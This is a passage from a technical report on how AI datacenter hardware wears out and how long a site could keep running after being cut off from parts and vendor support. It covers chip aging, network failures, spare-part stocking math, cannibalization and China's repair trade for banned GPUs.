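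Some of Oak Ridge's response needed no parts. Zimmer and colleagues estimated that a job on 4,000 of the old GPUs would fail every 11 hours on average, and one on 4,000 replacements every 57 hours. They changed the scheduler so that large jobs more often ran on machines with reliable GPUs, while small jobs and jobs that didn't use GPUs ran on the other machines. A cut-off site with both good and bad machines could do the same.

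Titan was still the world's twelfth-fastest supercomputer when the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) shut it down in its seventh year to make room for a successor. Economics therefore determined Titan's lifetime too.

### How a chip wears out

Four slow processes account for much of the wear in accelerators and their connections.

In electromigration, electrons flowing through a chip's thin copper wires push metal atoms along with them. Over years, atoms pile up in one place and leave a gap in another. The gap raises the wire's resistance and eventually breaks the circuit, or the pile touches a neighbouring wire and causes a short circuit. Higher currents and temperatures speed this up.

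Transistors also slow down with age. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. With use, the insulator under the gate traps electric charge, which raises the threshold and makes the transistor switch more slowly. Designers leave a margin for this delay. Once the delay exceeds the margin, the chip makes mistakes at its normal clock speed, although it may still calculate correctly at a lower one. Jouppi and colleagues name aging silicon as one cause of silent data corruption. Google's Ironwood TPU, from 2025, has built-in tests to find newly faulty chips while the fleet is in service.

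A transistor's gate insulator can also break down. It is only a few nanometres thick, and the voltage across it gradually creates defects. When enough defects line up to form a path, current leaks through and the transistor may stop working. This process is very sensitive to voltage, so lowering the voltage slightly can make the insulator last considerably longer.

Solder fatigue affects the joints that hold a chip in its package and the package on its board. The chip, package and board expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the solder. Each cycle of heating and cooling lengthens tiny cracks until a joint opens. As a rough rule, the number of cycles a joint survives falls with the square of the temperature swing, so halving the swing gives about four times as many cycles. A steady load is therefore easier on solder than frequent stops and starts, but large AI jobs are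 rarely steady. Vahdat describes them as alternating between calculation and communication so sharply that power companies notice swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. It is unclear how much those short swings fatigue the solder.

Too much gold can also weaken solder. During Titan's acceptance tests, solder cracked because the connector pins had too much gold on them, Oak Ridge Today reported. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors.

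### What ten degrees is worth

Engineers usually estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry. It gives the rate of a heat-driven process as

rate = *A* e^(−*E*/*kT*),

where *A* is a constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *E* is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms or charges must overcome for the damage to proceed. Each wear process has its own value.

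If a process takes a fixed amount of damage to kill a chip, halving the rate doubles the life. The gain from running cooler is therefore

life gain = e^[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*cool − 1/*T*hot)].

For example, suppose that a chip runs at 70°C instead of 80°C, and that the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics:

1. The temperatures are 343.15 and 353.15 kelvins, and the difference between their inverses is 0.0000825.
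2. *E*/*k* is 0.7 divided by 8.617 × 10⁻⁵, or about 8,120.
3. The product is 0.67, and e^0.67 is about 1.95.

So the chip lasts almost twice as long. This is the source of the rule of thumb that running ten degrees cooler doubles a component's life. The result depends heavily on the assumed activation energy. At 0.3 electronvolts, the chip's life is only a third longer, and at 0.9 it is 2.4 times as long.

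Running chips cooler reduces only the damage that heat causes. If 2% of a site's chips fail permanently each year and heat-driven wear causes half of those failures, running ten degrees cooler cuts the annual failure rate to about 1.5%. The time until 10% of the chips have failed then rises by a third, from 5.3 years to 7.

### Lower clocks and power caps

A site can keep its chips cooler without new equipment by running them more slowly. Operators can set a power cap in software, and the chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay within it. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so if both fall by 10%, that power falls by about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Total power falls by a smaller percentage, because some power leaks away whatever the clock speed, and the memory needs power too.

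Using less power also keeps a chip cooler. If a chip runs 40°C hotter than its coolant at full power, cutting its power by 27% would reduce that difference to about 29°C, making the chip 11°C cooler. By the calculation above, its heat-driven wear would then take about twice as long, and the lower voltage would further protect the gate insulators. Dirty coolant could cancel the gain by making the chip run hotter.

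A cap also lowers performance. A job that depends on calculation speed would lose about 10% of its output, while one that mostly waits for memory or the network would lose less. A cap may not be worthwhile for the first kind of job if the site must stay above 90% of its original output, because it would leave no room for further losses from the first day.

Even without that threshold, a cap may take a long time to pay off. Let *h* be the annual loss rate at full speed and *g* the lower rate with the cap. The capped site starts at 90% of full output and draws level after

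*t* = ln(1/0.9) / (*h* − *g*).

With loss rates of 2% and 1.5%, that takes about 21 years. If 9% of chips failed permanently each year, all from heat-driven wear, and the cap halved that rate, it would take a little over two years.

The case for a cap is much stronger if the chips would otherwise wear out soon. If most chips would wear out in year six at full speed and in year twelve with the cap, giving up 10% of output would roughly double the site's useful life. An operator who waits for failures to rise before setting a cap would avoid giving up output too early, but by then the chips would already have most of the damage. Capping only the hottest chips would reduce output less, and on Titan those chips were the most likely to fail.

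The unnamed architect in Shilov's article recommended lower utilization, which means leaving chips idle part of the time. That is usually a worse choice, because a chip that works half the time does half the work, and if it cools down between jobs, its solder goes through more thermal cycles.

| Cause of failure | What a lower clock and voltage do |
|---|---|
| Electromigration | Slow it, through less current and less heat |
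| Transistor aging | Slow it (a lower clock can also keep an aged chip usable) |
| Insulator breakdown | Slow it, mainly through the lower voltage |
| Solder fatigue | Help if temperature swings become smaller |
| A bad component, such as Titan's resistors | May delay failure if heat speeds it up, but don't remove the defect |
| Loose connectors, leaks and firmware faults | Little or nothing |

### The newest chips

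The old fleets are weak evidence about the newest accelerators, which use far more power. Based on figures from Jouppi and colleagues, a full Ironwood system has a power rating 123 times that of a 2017 TPU system and 36 times as many chips, so its power rating per chip is about 3.4 times as high. Each Ironwood TPU also has eight memory stacks, compared with two in the 2017 model, so more parts can fail.

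With liquid cooling, a chip can draw more power without running hotter. Delta's liquid-cooled H100s averaged about 37°C, and Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid since 2018. But an average temperature doesn't show hot spots or how much the temperature swings.

Recent chips haven't been in use long enough to settle the question. The first H100s are about four years old, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have been in customers' data centers for only about two years. Delta's H100 records and Lablup's Blackwell records each cover less than five months. If Blackwell boards have a defect like the one in Titan's resistors, which took two and a half years to appear, it may not have shown up yet.

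## Servers, racks, networks and storage around the chips

Because one failed part can idle many working accelerators, a data center can lose computing power much faster than it loses chips.

Suppose that 1% of accelerators fail permanently each year, slightly more than on the Delta supercomputer, and that nobody replaces them. If they fail independently, the chance that all accelerators in a group of *n* still work after a year is 0.99^*n*.

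| Group | Share with a dead GPU after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four-GPU server | 3.9% | 11% |
| Eight-GPU server | 7.7% | 21% |
| 72-GPU rack | 51% | 89% |

After the first year, 99% of the GPUs would still work. But an operator who switched off every server or rack with a dead GPU in it would lose about 8% of capacity with eight-GPU servers and half with 72-GPU racks.

Large training jobs often use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across a group of GPUs that must exchange results as they work. The groups are normally the same size, so one failed GPU can idle the rest of its group. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that with groups of 64, a cluster of 32,000 GPUs falls to 94% availability when 0.1% of its GPUs have failed. Those 32 or so failed GPUs are nearly all in different groups, so they idle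 about 2,000 others.

Arfeen and colleagues also simulated 15 days of failures at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3. For 81% of that time, more than 0.1% of GPUs were out of service. This is probably too pessimistic for a normal site, because they assumed that 78% of failures were hardware faults that took three to five days to fix, while Delta's servers usually returned to service within hours. The simulation is too optimistic about permanent GPU failures at a site with no spares, because those GPUs would stay out of service.

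### Why a rack can usually carry on

In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU has its own connections to the rack's switch trays, so the others can still reach each other when one dies. CoreWeave keeps a rack in service when one of its 18 servers is down. A dead GPU then takes all four GPUs in its server out of use, or only itself if the software can use the other three.

Operators plan for this by keeping spare capacity in each rack. CoreWeave's *topology scheduling* advises customers to use at most 16 of a rack's 18 servers for one block of work. Crusoe, another cloud company, describes a training job that similarly uses 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs. AWS's *Reserve Flexible Training Plans for ML workloads* recommends keeping one server per rack as a spare so that AWS can quickly replace a failed one.

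These reserves can run small jobs. NVIDIA simulated a cluster of 5,000 servers in which small jobs went mainly to the last two servers of each rack, and GPU use came within about 1% of the theoretical maximum. But a site that does this has to give up the small jobs when it needs the servers for a large one. According to *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, companies across the industry can end up buying 10–20% more hardware than they need, as a buffer against failures.

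If only chips fail, a reserve of two servers per rack lasts fairly long. At the 1% rate, 97% of racks would still have 16 fully working servers after one year, 84% after two years and 66% after three. A rack that drops to 15 can no longer hold a block of 16, but CoreWeave also suggests blocks of eight, four, two and one, which together use all 15 servers. Technicians could also move working servers between racks to assemble full ones.

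Better software would reduce the loss further. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group that has lost two of its 64 GPUs continue with a smaller share of the work. In their simulations, this kept the loss of training speed to about 3% even with many failed GPUs. Giving the surviving GPUs extra power could bring the loss below 1%, but that needs a new rack design, which a cut-off site couldn't buy. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) describes a way of connecting GPUs with optical switches that wastes less than a tenth as many GPUs after faults as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack or Google's TPUv4 system, but a cut-off site couldn't buy that either.

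The parts that all 72 GPUs share, especially the switch trays and the copper cabling behind them, limit how far a rack can degrade gracefully. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the cabling in GB200 racks was still unreliable after extensive testing, that diagnostic tools were poor, and that nobody had yet done a large training run on these racks. The problems turned out to be manageable. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI training job on 50,000 GPUs in a GB200 cluster. But a site that had lost Nvidia's support in mid-2025 would have had to solve these problems by itself.

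Power supplies are less of a concern. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists eight power shelves per rack, each with six supplies of 5.5 kilowatts. Together they can deliver 264 kilowatts, and the rack draws about 120, so in theory 22 of the 48 supplies could carry the load. Much of this surplus lets the rack survive the loss of one of its incoming power feeds, and a site that used it up would lose that protection.

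### Flapping links

Many connections between racks are optical fibres. At each end a transceiver, a plug about the size of a finger, uses a laser to turn electrical signals into light and a detector to turn light back into electrical signals. Lasers dim with age, and heat speeds this up. The transceiver can compensate for a while by running more current through the laser, but eventually it needs replacing.

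Far more often, a link flaps, dropping and then returning, sometimes within milliseconds. Typically the signal is only just strong enough, so a small disturbance causes more errors than the receiver can correct. Dust is a common cause, because the core that carries the light in one long-distance type of fibre is only about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, and one speck can block much of it. A poorly seated plug can have a similar effect. Cleaning the fibre end restores the light, and reinserting the plug restores its alignment and electrical contact, so neither fix uses up a part.

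*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry slide with planning assumptions of 10 million hours between permanent failures of an optical transceiver and 300,000 hours between flaps. Real rates may differ. At the assumed rates, about 0.09% of transceivers fail permanently each year, and flaps are 33 times as common as permanent failures. A 2023 cluster of 20,000 GPUs with 100,000 transceivers would have a permanent failure every four days and a flap every three hours.

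Alibaba's measurements, cited by Borrill, show that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. Alibaba also found that 0.051% of those switches have a critical error or crash each month, or about 0.6% a year. The link rate is almost eight times the slide's rate for dead transceivers. Both rates could be right, because a link can also fail through its cable, its ports or dirt, and a technician may be able to fix it without a new transceiver.

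*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour if each of these links lasted five years on average. That average means a failure rate of about 20% a year, much higher than Alibaba's. At Alibaba's rate, 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours.

### Faults that traffic can avoid, and faults that strand machines

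A large network has many routes between any two switches, so it can lose some of them with little effect. But if a server has only one connection to its first switch, losing that connection cuts off every GPU that depends on it.

In the network that Araujo and colleagues describe, which OpenAI and Microsoft use, each network card spreads its data over a hundred or more routes and stops using a failed route within tens of microseconds. This rerouting kept a very large training job running at almost the same speed while links between switches constantly dropped and reconnected. The operators leave these unstable links in service and give their repair low priority, partly because a technician who repairs one link often disturbs its neighbours. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, four upper-level switches needed rebooting. In the case the paper shows in detail, the job slowed briefly when the switch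 failed, and the reboot had no effect on its speed.

The same design also protects the first connection by splitting each card's link into four or eight slower ones that lead to different switches. With eight, a card loses about 12% of its bandwidth when one fails. In the job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a switch made four of these links flap, and the job slowed by about 25% for a minute before recovering fully. But if the transceiver on the network card flaps, the card loses all its links and the job fails. Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

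Older or simpler networks have weaker protection. In the conventional design that Araujo and colleagues use for comparison, each first-level switch serves 32 network cards, and its failure cuts off all of them. Rebooting can fix some of these failures. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 switches in which software bugs caused 17% of failures.

At Alibaba's link failure rate, roughly 2.7% of four-GPU servers would lose a link in a year without repairs, assuming each server has four cards with one link each. That is less than the 3.9% that would lose a GPU at the 1% rate, and staff with cleaning tools could restore some of those links. If links between switches failed equally often and nobody touched them, about 3% would be dead after five years, which would have little effect on a network with good rerouting.

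Without good rerouting, a link that half works can do more harm than a dead one. In a network that spreads each stream of data over all routes, one noisy link out of about 2,000 would corrupt roughly 3% of the packets in every large stream going to the switch below it (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025). Slow links are a problem too, because the GPUs in a training job wait for the slowest one. Ferrero and colleagues report that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer. Borrill notes that the connection to a GPU or network card inside a server can drop to less than a twelfth of its normal speed without any error being logged. The main difficulty is noticing this, because a reset will probably fix it, as on IBM's cluster.

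A cut-off may reduce network failures caused by human error. As Facebook's devices and their settings grew more complex, human errors caused twice as many network incidents as hardware did, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). A site that no longer expands has less reason to change its settings, though its staff may make more mistakes if they have to improvise.

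### Other parts of the server

*SHIFT* (2025), a paper on surviving network faults, reports that Alibaba attributed 9.1% of its training failures to network cards and another 6.7% to optics. It also notes that optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables.

Meta's Llama 3 run gives rough failure rates for several other parts. Over 54 days on 2,048 servers, Meta blamed seven unexpected stops on network cards, three on solid-state drives, three on power supplies and two on the servers' ordinary memory modules. At that pace, drives and power supplies would each stop the job at about 1% of servers a year, and memory modules at about 0.7%. With one network card per GPU, about 0.3% of cards would stop the job each year. Rates based on so few failures are very uncertain, and they leave out parts that failed without stopping the job, such as one of several power supplies in a server.

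Most of these faults have at least a partial workaround. A server with a dead drive can often start up over the network, and one with a bad memory module can run with less memory. When a fan stops, the others speed up. If too many stop, the server slows down or switches itself off to avoid overheating.

### Storage

Drives hold the training data, the finished models and the checkpoints from which an interrupted training job restarts. Storage systems are designed to tolerate drive failures. In the simplest scheme, the system keeps three copies of everything on drives in different servers. When a drive fails, the system replaces the lost copies using the surviving ones. Erasure coding needs less space. For example, the system might cut a file into ten pieces, calculate four extra ones and put all 14 on different drives. It can then rebuild the file from any ten pieces.

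Neither method needs a new drive immediately, because the system can rebuild lost data in free space on the remaining drives. That space lasts almost nine years if it starts at 30% of capacity, 4% of drives fail each year (the high end of Schroeder and Gibson's range) and the amount of data stays the same.

This works only if drives fail a few at a time. Solid-state drives wear out as data is written to them, and drives that were bought together and used equally will approach their limit together. Checkpoints alone won't necessarily wear them out soon. If a job saves three copies of a 10-terabyte checkpoint every half hour to 15,000 terabytes of storage, it writes about a tenth of that capacity each day. Drives rated for one full overwrite a day for five years could in theory last 50 years at that rate. A small set of drives that takes all the writes first would wear out much sooner.

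Firmware bugs can make drives fail with less warning. In 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise told customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, about three years and nine months, and that the data on them would be unrecoverable. New firmware prevented the failure, but after a support cut-off there might be no new firmware. Keeping three copies of the data would not help if all three were on drives with the bug that were first switched on the same day. Copies on a different model of drive, or on drives that stay switched off, would survive.

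If the latest checkpoint is unreadable, a training job restarts from the previous one and loses the work done since then. The many pieces of a large checkpoint must all come from the same moment, and Borrill argues that a mismatch becomes almost certain as the number of pieces grows. But operators seem to manage in practice, since Meta's Llama 3 training job recovered from hundreds of interruptions.

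Losing every copy of a finished model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be much worse. The site would have to train the model again, even if all its accelerators still worked. Keeping extra copies makes this easy to prevent, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive.

### Failure rates and fixes by part

The rates below come from different clusters and count different kinds of failure, so they don't add up to a total for a site.

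| Part | Annual failure rate | Machines affected | Fix needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 0.4–0.8% replaced (Delta) | One server, or one GPU if software can use the rest | New chip or board |
| Switch trays and copper cabling in a rack | No rate; unreliable in 2025 (Patel and Nishball) | Up to 72 GPUs | Reboot, reseating or new part |
| Link between network card and switch | 0.7% (Alibaba) | One server, or part of its bandwidth | Cleaning, reseating, or new cable or transceiver |
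| First-level switch | 0.6% with a critical error or crash (Alibaba) | 32 network cards in a conventional design | Reboot or new switch |
| Optical transceiver, dead | 0.09% (industry assumption) | One server if on its network card, almost none if between switches | New transceiver |
| Optical transceiver, flapping | 3% (industry assumption) | The same, usually for seconds | Often none, otherwise cleaning or reseating |
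| Network card | 0.3% (Llama 3) | One server | Reset, reseating or new card |
| Solid-state drive in a server | 1% of servers (Llama 3) | One server | New drive, or starting up over the network |
| Server power supply | 1% of servers (Llama 3) | None until the surplus runs out | New supply |
| Memory module | 0.7% of servers (Llama 3) | One server | Reseating, new module, or running with less memory |
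| Fan | No separate rate | None at first, then one server | New fan |

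## How long spare parts, salvage and repair last

A parts cut-off reduces output only once the site runs out of something it needs. Most sites would soon run short of some parts, because operators plan their stocks around delivery times of hours or weeks.

### What operators keep now

Operators get replacements from four sources. Running spares are complete servers, installed and switched on, that take over when another server fails. Shelf spares are loose parts in the storeroom. Manufacturers and logistics companies hold more parts in depots, and under warranty the manufacturer exchanges broken parts for working ones. Only the first two sources would still be available after a parts cut-off.

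The large AI companies don't publish how many spare parts they stock, but US government laboratories publish what they require from suppliers. NERSC (2024), the energy department's computing center in Berkeley, wants enough parts on site for two weeks of normal repairs, plus spare servers equal to at least 1% of the system. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) sets the same requirements. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) wants a month of parts for its next machine, and the supplier must recalculate the stock at least every six months. These are terms for bidders, so the final contracts may differ.

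Commercial operators seem to keep more running spares. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, experienced cloud companies with clusters of over 4,000 GPUs reserve 2–6% of their servers. If 2% of servers crashed each month, as on IBM's cluster, and nobody repaired them, that reserve would last one to three months. If technicians could fix everything except dead accelerators, and 1% of accelerators failed each year, the reserve would supply enough replacements for two to six years.

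Depots can supply replacement parts quickly while they remain available. The logistics company GXO aims to deliver urgent parts within two hours (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* offers replacement within four hours from more than 50 service centers, though a new on-site service can take up to eight weeks to set up. Under the standard contract for its DGX servers, NVIDIA ships a replacement for the next business day, but only after one of its engineers has confirmed the fault and the customer's right to support. A support cut-off would therefore stop these replacements even if the depot were fully stocked.

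Nvidia doesn't publish its depot stocks either, but its warranty reserve gives a rough idea of how many claims it expects. OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual* puts the reserve at $2.95 billion in spring 2026, or 3.6% of the $81.6 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for that quarter. The reserve covers products sold over several years, so Nvidia doesn't seem to expect to replace a large share of its chips.

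Accelerators are the hardest part for a small owner to stock. Nvidia has sold spare parts for its DGX servers for years. The lists in NVIDIA (2018) and NVIDIA (2020) include fans, drives, power supplies, memory and network cards, but no GPUs. The *DGX B200 Service Manual* (NVIDIA, 2025) also does not list GPUs among the parts customers can replace themselves. An owner who wanted spare GPUs would probably have to buy whole servers.

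### How long a stock lasts

Suppose a site has *N* parts of one kind, a share *r* of them fails each year, and technicians replace each one. Over *t* years the site should expect to need

*D* = *N* × *r* × *t*

spares. The real number will vary by chance. If failures are independent, its standard deviation is the square root of *D*, and for 95% confidence of having enough, the site needs

stock = *D* + 1.65 × √*D*.

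For 100,000 GPUs that fail at 1% a year, *D* is 3,000 over three years. The square root of 3,000 is about 55, so the margin is 90 and the site needs 3,090 spares. A stock of 3,000, or 3% of the GPUs, would last about two years and 11 months with 95% confidence.

Engineers at Britain's Central Laser Facility use almost the same rule for their optics. *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) gives their minimum stock as *M* + 2√*M*, where *M* is the number of parts likely to fail before a new one can arrive. Under the laboratories' two-week rule, a 100,000-GPU site that replaces 1% of its GPUs a year would expect to replace 38 in two weeks and would need about 49 spares to be 95% confident of having enough. After a cut-off, no more would arrive, and those 49 would last two or three weeks.

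The margin covers bad luck but not a wrong failure rate, which is a much bigger risk. A rate of 3% a year for H100s is consistent with Delta's records, and it would use up the three-year stock in one year. A defect shared by many parts, like the one in Titan's resistors, would use it up even faster.

Spares also run out faster when GPUs are soldered to a shared board. In many eight-GPU servers, each GPU is a separate module that a technician can unscrew. In a GB200 server, two GPUs and an ordinary processor are soldered to one board, so replacing one dead GPU uses up a board with two. If 1% of GPUs die each year, about 2% of boards need replacing, and a 3% stock of spares lasts half as long as it would with separate modules.

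Cheap parts such as fan modules can run out even sooner. If the 100,000 GPUs are in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and we assume that each server has ten fan modules and that 4% of the modules fail each year, the site would need 5,000 replacement modules a year.

| Part | Number installed | Annual failure rate | 3% stock | How long it lasts, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU on its own module | 100,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 2 years 11 months |
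| Board with two GPUs | 50,000 | 2% | 1,500 | 17 months |
| Fan module | 125,000 | 4% | 3,750 | just under 9 months |

If this site stocked spares equal to 3% of every installed part, some would last three years, but the spare fans would run out in the ninth month, two years before the spare GPUs. Every later fan failure would be permanent, though servers wouldn't all stop at once because the remaining fans in each one can speed up. To last three years, the site would need about 15,200 spare fan modules, or 12% of the number installed.

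The square-root rule is unreliable for parts that a site has only a few of, so it is better to use the Poisson distribution directly. If each of ten units has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the expected demand over three years is 0.3 spares. The chance of no failures is 74%, and the chance of at most one is 96%, so one spare is enough. Laboratories that run particle accelerators follow a similar rule. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) recommends at least one spare for everything that can break, ideally bought during construction.

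### Taking parts from dead machines

Once the spare parts run out, the site can only take parts from its own broken machines. A scrapped DGX B200 with one dead GPU could supply seven working GPUs, six power supplies, two boot drives, and its fans, memory modules and network cards.

Cannibalization concentrates scattered losses in fewer machines. If 1% of GPUs die each year, about 3,000 of the 100,000 will be dead after three years, spread over roughly 2,700 of the 12,500 servers. If the operator needs all eight GPUs in a server to work, 21% of capacity will be lost. The dead GPUs would fill only about 370 servers, so technicians could cut the loss to 3% by taking the good GPUs out of that many damaged servers and using them to repair the rest. This would mean moving about 2,300 GPUs, or two a day over the three years.

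Cannibalization also helps when several kinds of part are failing at once, because each donor server supplies all of them. Suppose a server stopped whenever any of its ten fans failed. With a 4% annual failure rate per fan and no spares, a third of servers would stop in the first year. With perfect cannibalization, the site would lose only 4% of its servers, because 96% of the fans would still work and technicians could use them to keep 96% of the servers running. The donors would also contain more than enough GPUs to replace the 1% that died. Under ideal conditions, then, the share of servers lost is only as high as the failure rate of the essential part that fails most often.

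Real sites would do worse. Parts have to match: all the power supplies in a DGX B200 must come from the same manufacturer, according to Nvidia's manual, and a transplanted network card may need different firmware. Moving soldered parts requires a workshop. Each transplant also risks bending a pin or damaging a connector, and the donated parts are as old as the ones they replace. If the fault comes from a defect shared by all parts of that type, as on Titan, the donated parts have it too.

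Cannibalizing servers for parts helps less where the software can run on seven of a server's eight GPUs, because a server with one dead GPU can stay in use.

### China's trade in repairing banned GPUs

Some dead modules can be repaired, and the best evidence on how many comes from China. The US banned sales of A100s and H100s to China in 2022, and Nvidia can't legally supply repairs or replacements for those chips there. Smugglers brought in many anyway, and independent workshops now fix them.

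BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen companies doing these repairs. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began working on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another, which used to rent out GPUs, could repair up to 200 a month. At its peak monthly rate, the first company could in principle repair 6,000 GPUs a year. A site with 100,000 GPUs would lose 1,000 a year at a 1% annual failure rate.

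The larger company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) to repair a GPU. That was about 3–6% of the black-market price of an H100, which TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives as $45,000 to $53,000.

The workshops test software, repair fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Shilov's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* says they can probably also replace small components such as capacitors and resistors, fix damaged pins and resolder a GPU to its board. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes shops that salvage valuable chips from dead circuit boards. Such a workshop might have been able to fix faults like Titan's failed resistors.

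Shilov says that nobody can repair a cracked chip or one whose layers have separated, though both faults are relatively rare. A board workshop probably can't fix faulty high-bandwidth memory either, because it is inside the chip's package and technicians can't unsolder it separately, as they can the memory chips on a gaming card. A workshop therefore probably couldn't have saved Delta's two dead H100s, which had memory faults, but it might have saved some of the four dead A100s. None of these companies has published a success rate, so it is unclear what share of dead accelerators they could save.

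People in the trade told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Taken literally, this would mean 20–50% of GPUs need repair each year, far more than the rates implied by Delta or even Meta's Llama 3 run. But repairers mostly see chips that have broken, and their figure includes faults as minor as a worn fan. Many of the smuggled chips had also run around the clock for years without the manufacturer's support.

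China's experience is encouraging for a cut-off site, but its workshops, unlike such a site, can buy ordinary electronic components and get dead boards from many owners. A cut-off site would have to stock components, soldering equipment and test machines in advance. It would also need people who can do the repairs, though the larger company's quick growth suggests that experienced repairers of gaming GPUs can learn the work within months.

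### Software, licenses and diagnosis

Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted chips without approved support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The Chinese companies whose H100s have run for years would presumably disagree. Drivers and firmware don't normally stop working when updates end. NERSC gives its supplier six months to deliver ordinary updates after their general release, and Los Alamos allows a year, so both laboratories accept that their machines will run for long periods without the latest version. (Both want security fixes promptly.)

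A few kinds of software could stop machines, at least for a while:

| What ends | Effect | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware updates | Machines keep running with their existing bugs | Avoid whatever triggers the bug, or reset on a schedule |
| Fixes for timed firmware faults | Machines can stop together, like the drives that failed after 32,768 hours | Stagger start dates, or write a fix |
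| Security patches | Machines keep running but are easier to attack | Disconnect them from the internet |
| Time-limited licenses | Some programs stop or restrict the hardware | Switch to software that needs no license |
| Security certificates | Programs refuse to connect to each other | Issue new certificates on site |
| The manufacturer's diagnostic help | Repairs take longer and use more parts | Build up their own tests and records |

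Licenses are the most direct way for a supplier to interfere, and some suppliers withdrew licenses from customers in Russia. Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines restricts the GPU if the software can't obtain a valid license. An AI company can avoid this by giving each job whole GPUs, which large jobs need anyway. Certificates are usually easier to manage. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters, the standard certificates expire after a year, but staff can renew them without contacting anyone. A site should also keep its own copies of firmware and installation files, because a replacement part may not work until its firmware matches.

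If chips needed regular permission from their manufacturer to run, they would stop working without it, no matter how many spare parts the data center had. The bills in Congress that BNN Bloomberg mentions would require location tracking, which alone doesn't turn a chip off.

Data centers would lose diagnostic help gradually. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google finds faults in its AI servers, each of which has over 100 replaceable parts. The server goes through many hours of tests, and software identifies the likely cause. A technician then tries a repair, often by removing a part and reconnecting it, and the tests run again. If several attempts fail, an expert takes over. Google built this system itself, so it would keep working after outside support was cut off.

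Google's newest diagnostic model cut downtime on GPU servers by 18% compared with the hand-written rules it replaced. Going back to those rules would raise downtime by about 22%, which matters little if servers are down 1% of the time. Wen and colleagues say it can take more than a year to collect enough repair data to train a good model from scratch for a new type of machine, so a site with very new servers would depend more on the manufacturer for diagnosis.

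Bad diagnosis also wastes spares, because technicians throw away parts that still work. This is often sensible while parts are plentiful, and NERSC even forbids its supplier from putting a suspect part back into the main system to see whether the fault returns. A cut-off site would do better to test every part it removed and keep the good ones as spares. This could make the stock last considerably longer if many of the removed parts still worked, as many of the hard drives that customers returned to one manufacturer did.

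### What a stockpile would cost

A three-year stock of spare accelerators costs about 3% as much as the cluster's accelerators. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price, which implies a US price of around $600,000. At that price, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each cost $7.5 billion, and 375 extra servers, containing 3,000 spare GPUs, cost $225 million. Those extra servers would also supply 3,750 fan modules. If a module costs $200, the other 11,450 needed for three years would add about $2.3 million.

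The cost would be below 3% of the whole project's cost, which also includes networking, buildings and substations. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* counts these separately. A ten-year stock at the same failure rate would be about 10% of the accelerators, or $760 million, but a ten-year estimate is much less reliable because accelerators wear out.

Buying the same 375 servers after the cut-off would cost almost $1.3 billion at the highest Chinese price, assuming smugglers could deliver them.

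The main reason not to stockpile spare accelerators is that an idle one earns nothing and soon becomes outdated. Operators can reduce that cost by running the spares until they are needed as replacements, but the spares then age with use, and operators would have to avoid counting them as ordinary capacity. A fast-growing company could build up a stock without outsiders noticing, since at OpenAI's recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, a 3% increase takes about eight days.

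## What liquid cooling and mechanical plant need

Cooling equipment needs maintenance even when nothing has broken, unlike spare GPUs, which can sit on a shelf until a server needs one. Coolant loses its protective chemicals, filters clog and pump seals wear. Without maintenance, a site could lose cooling for whole rows of racks while nearly all its chips still work.

### From the cold plate to the outside air

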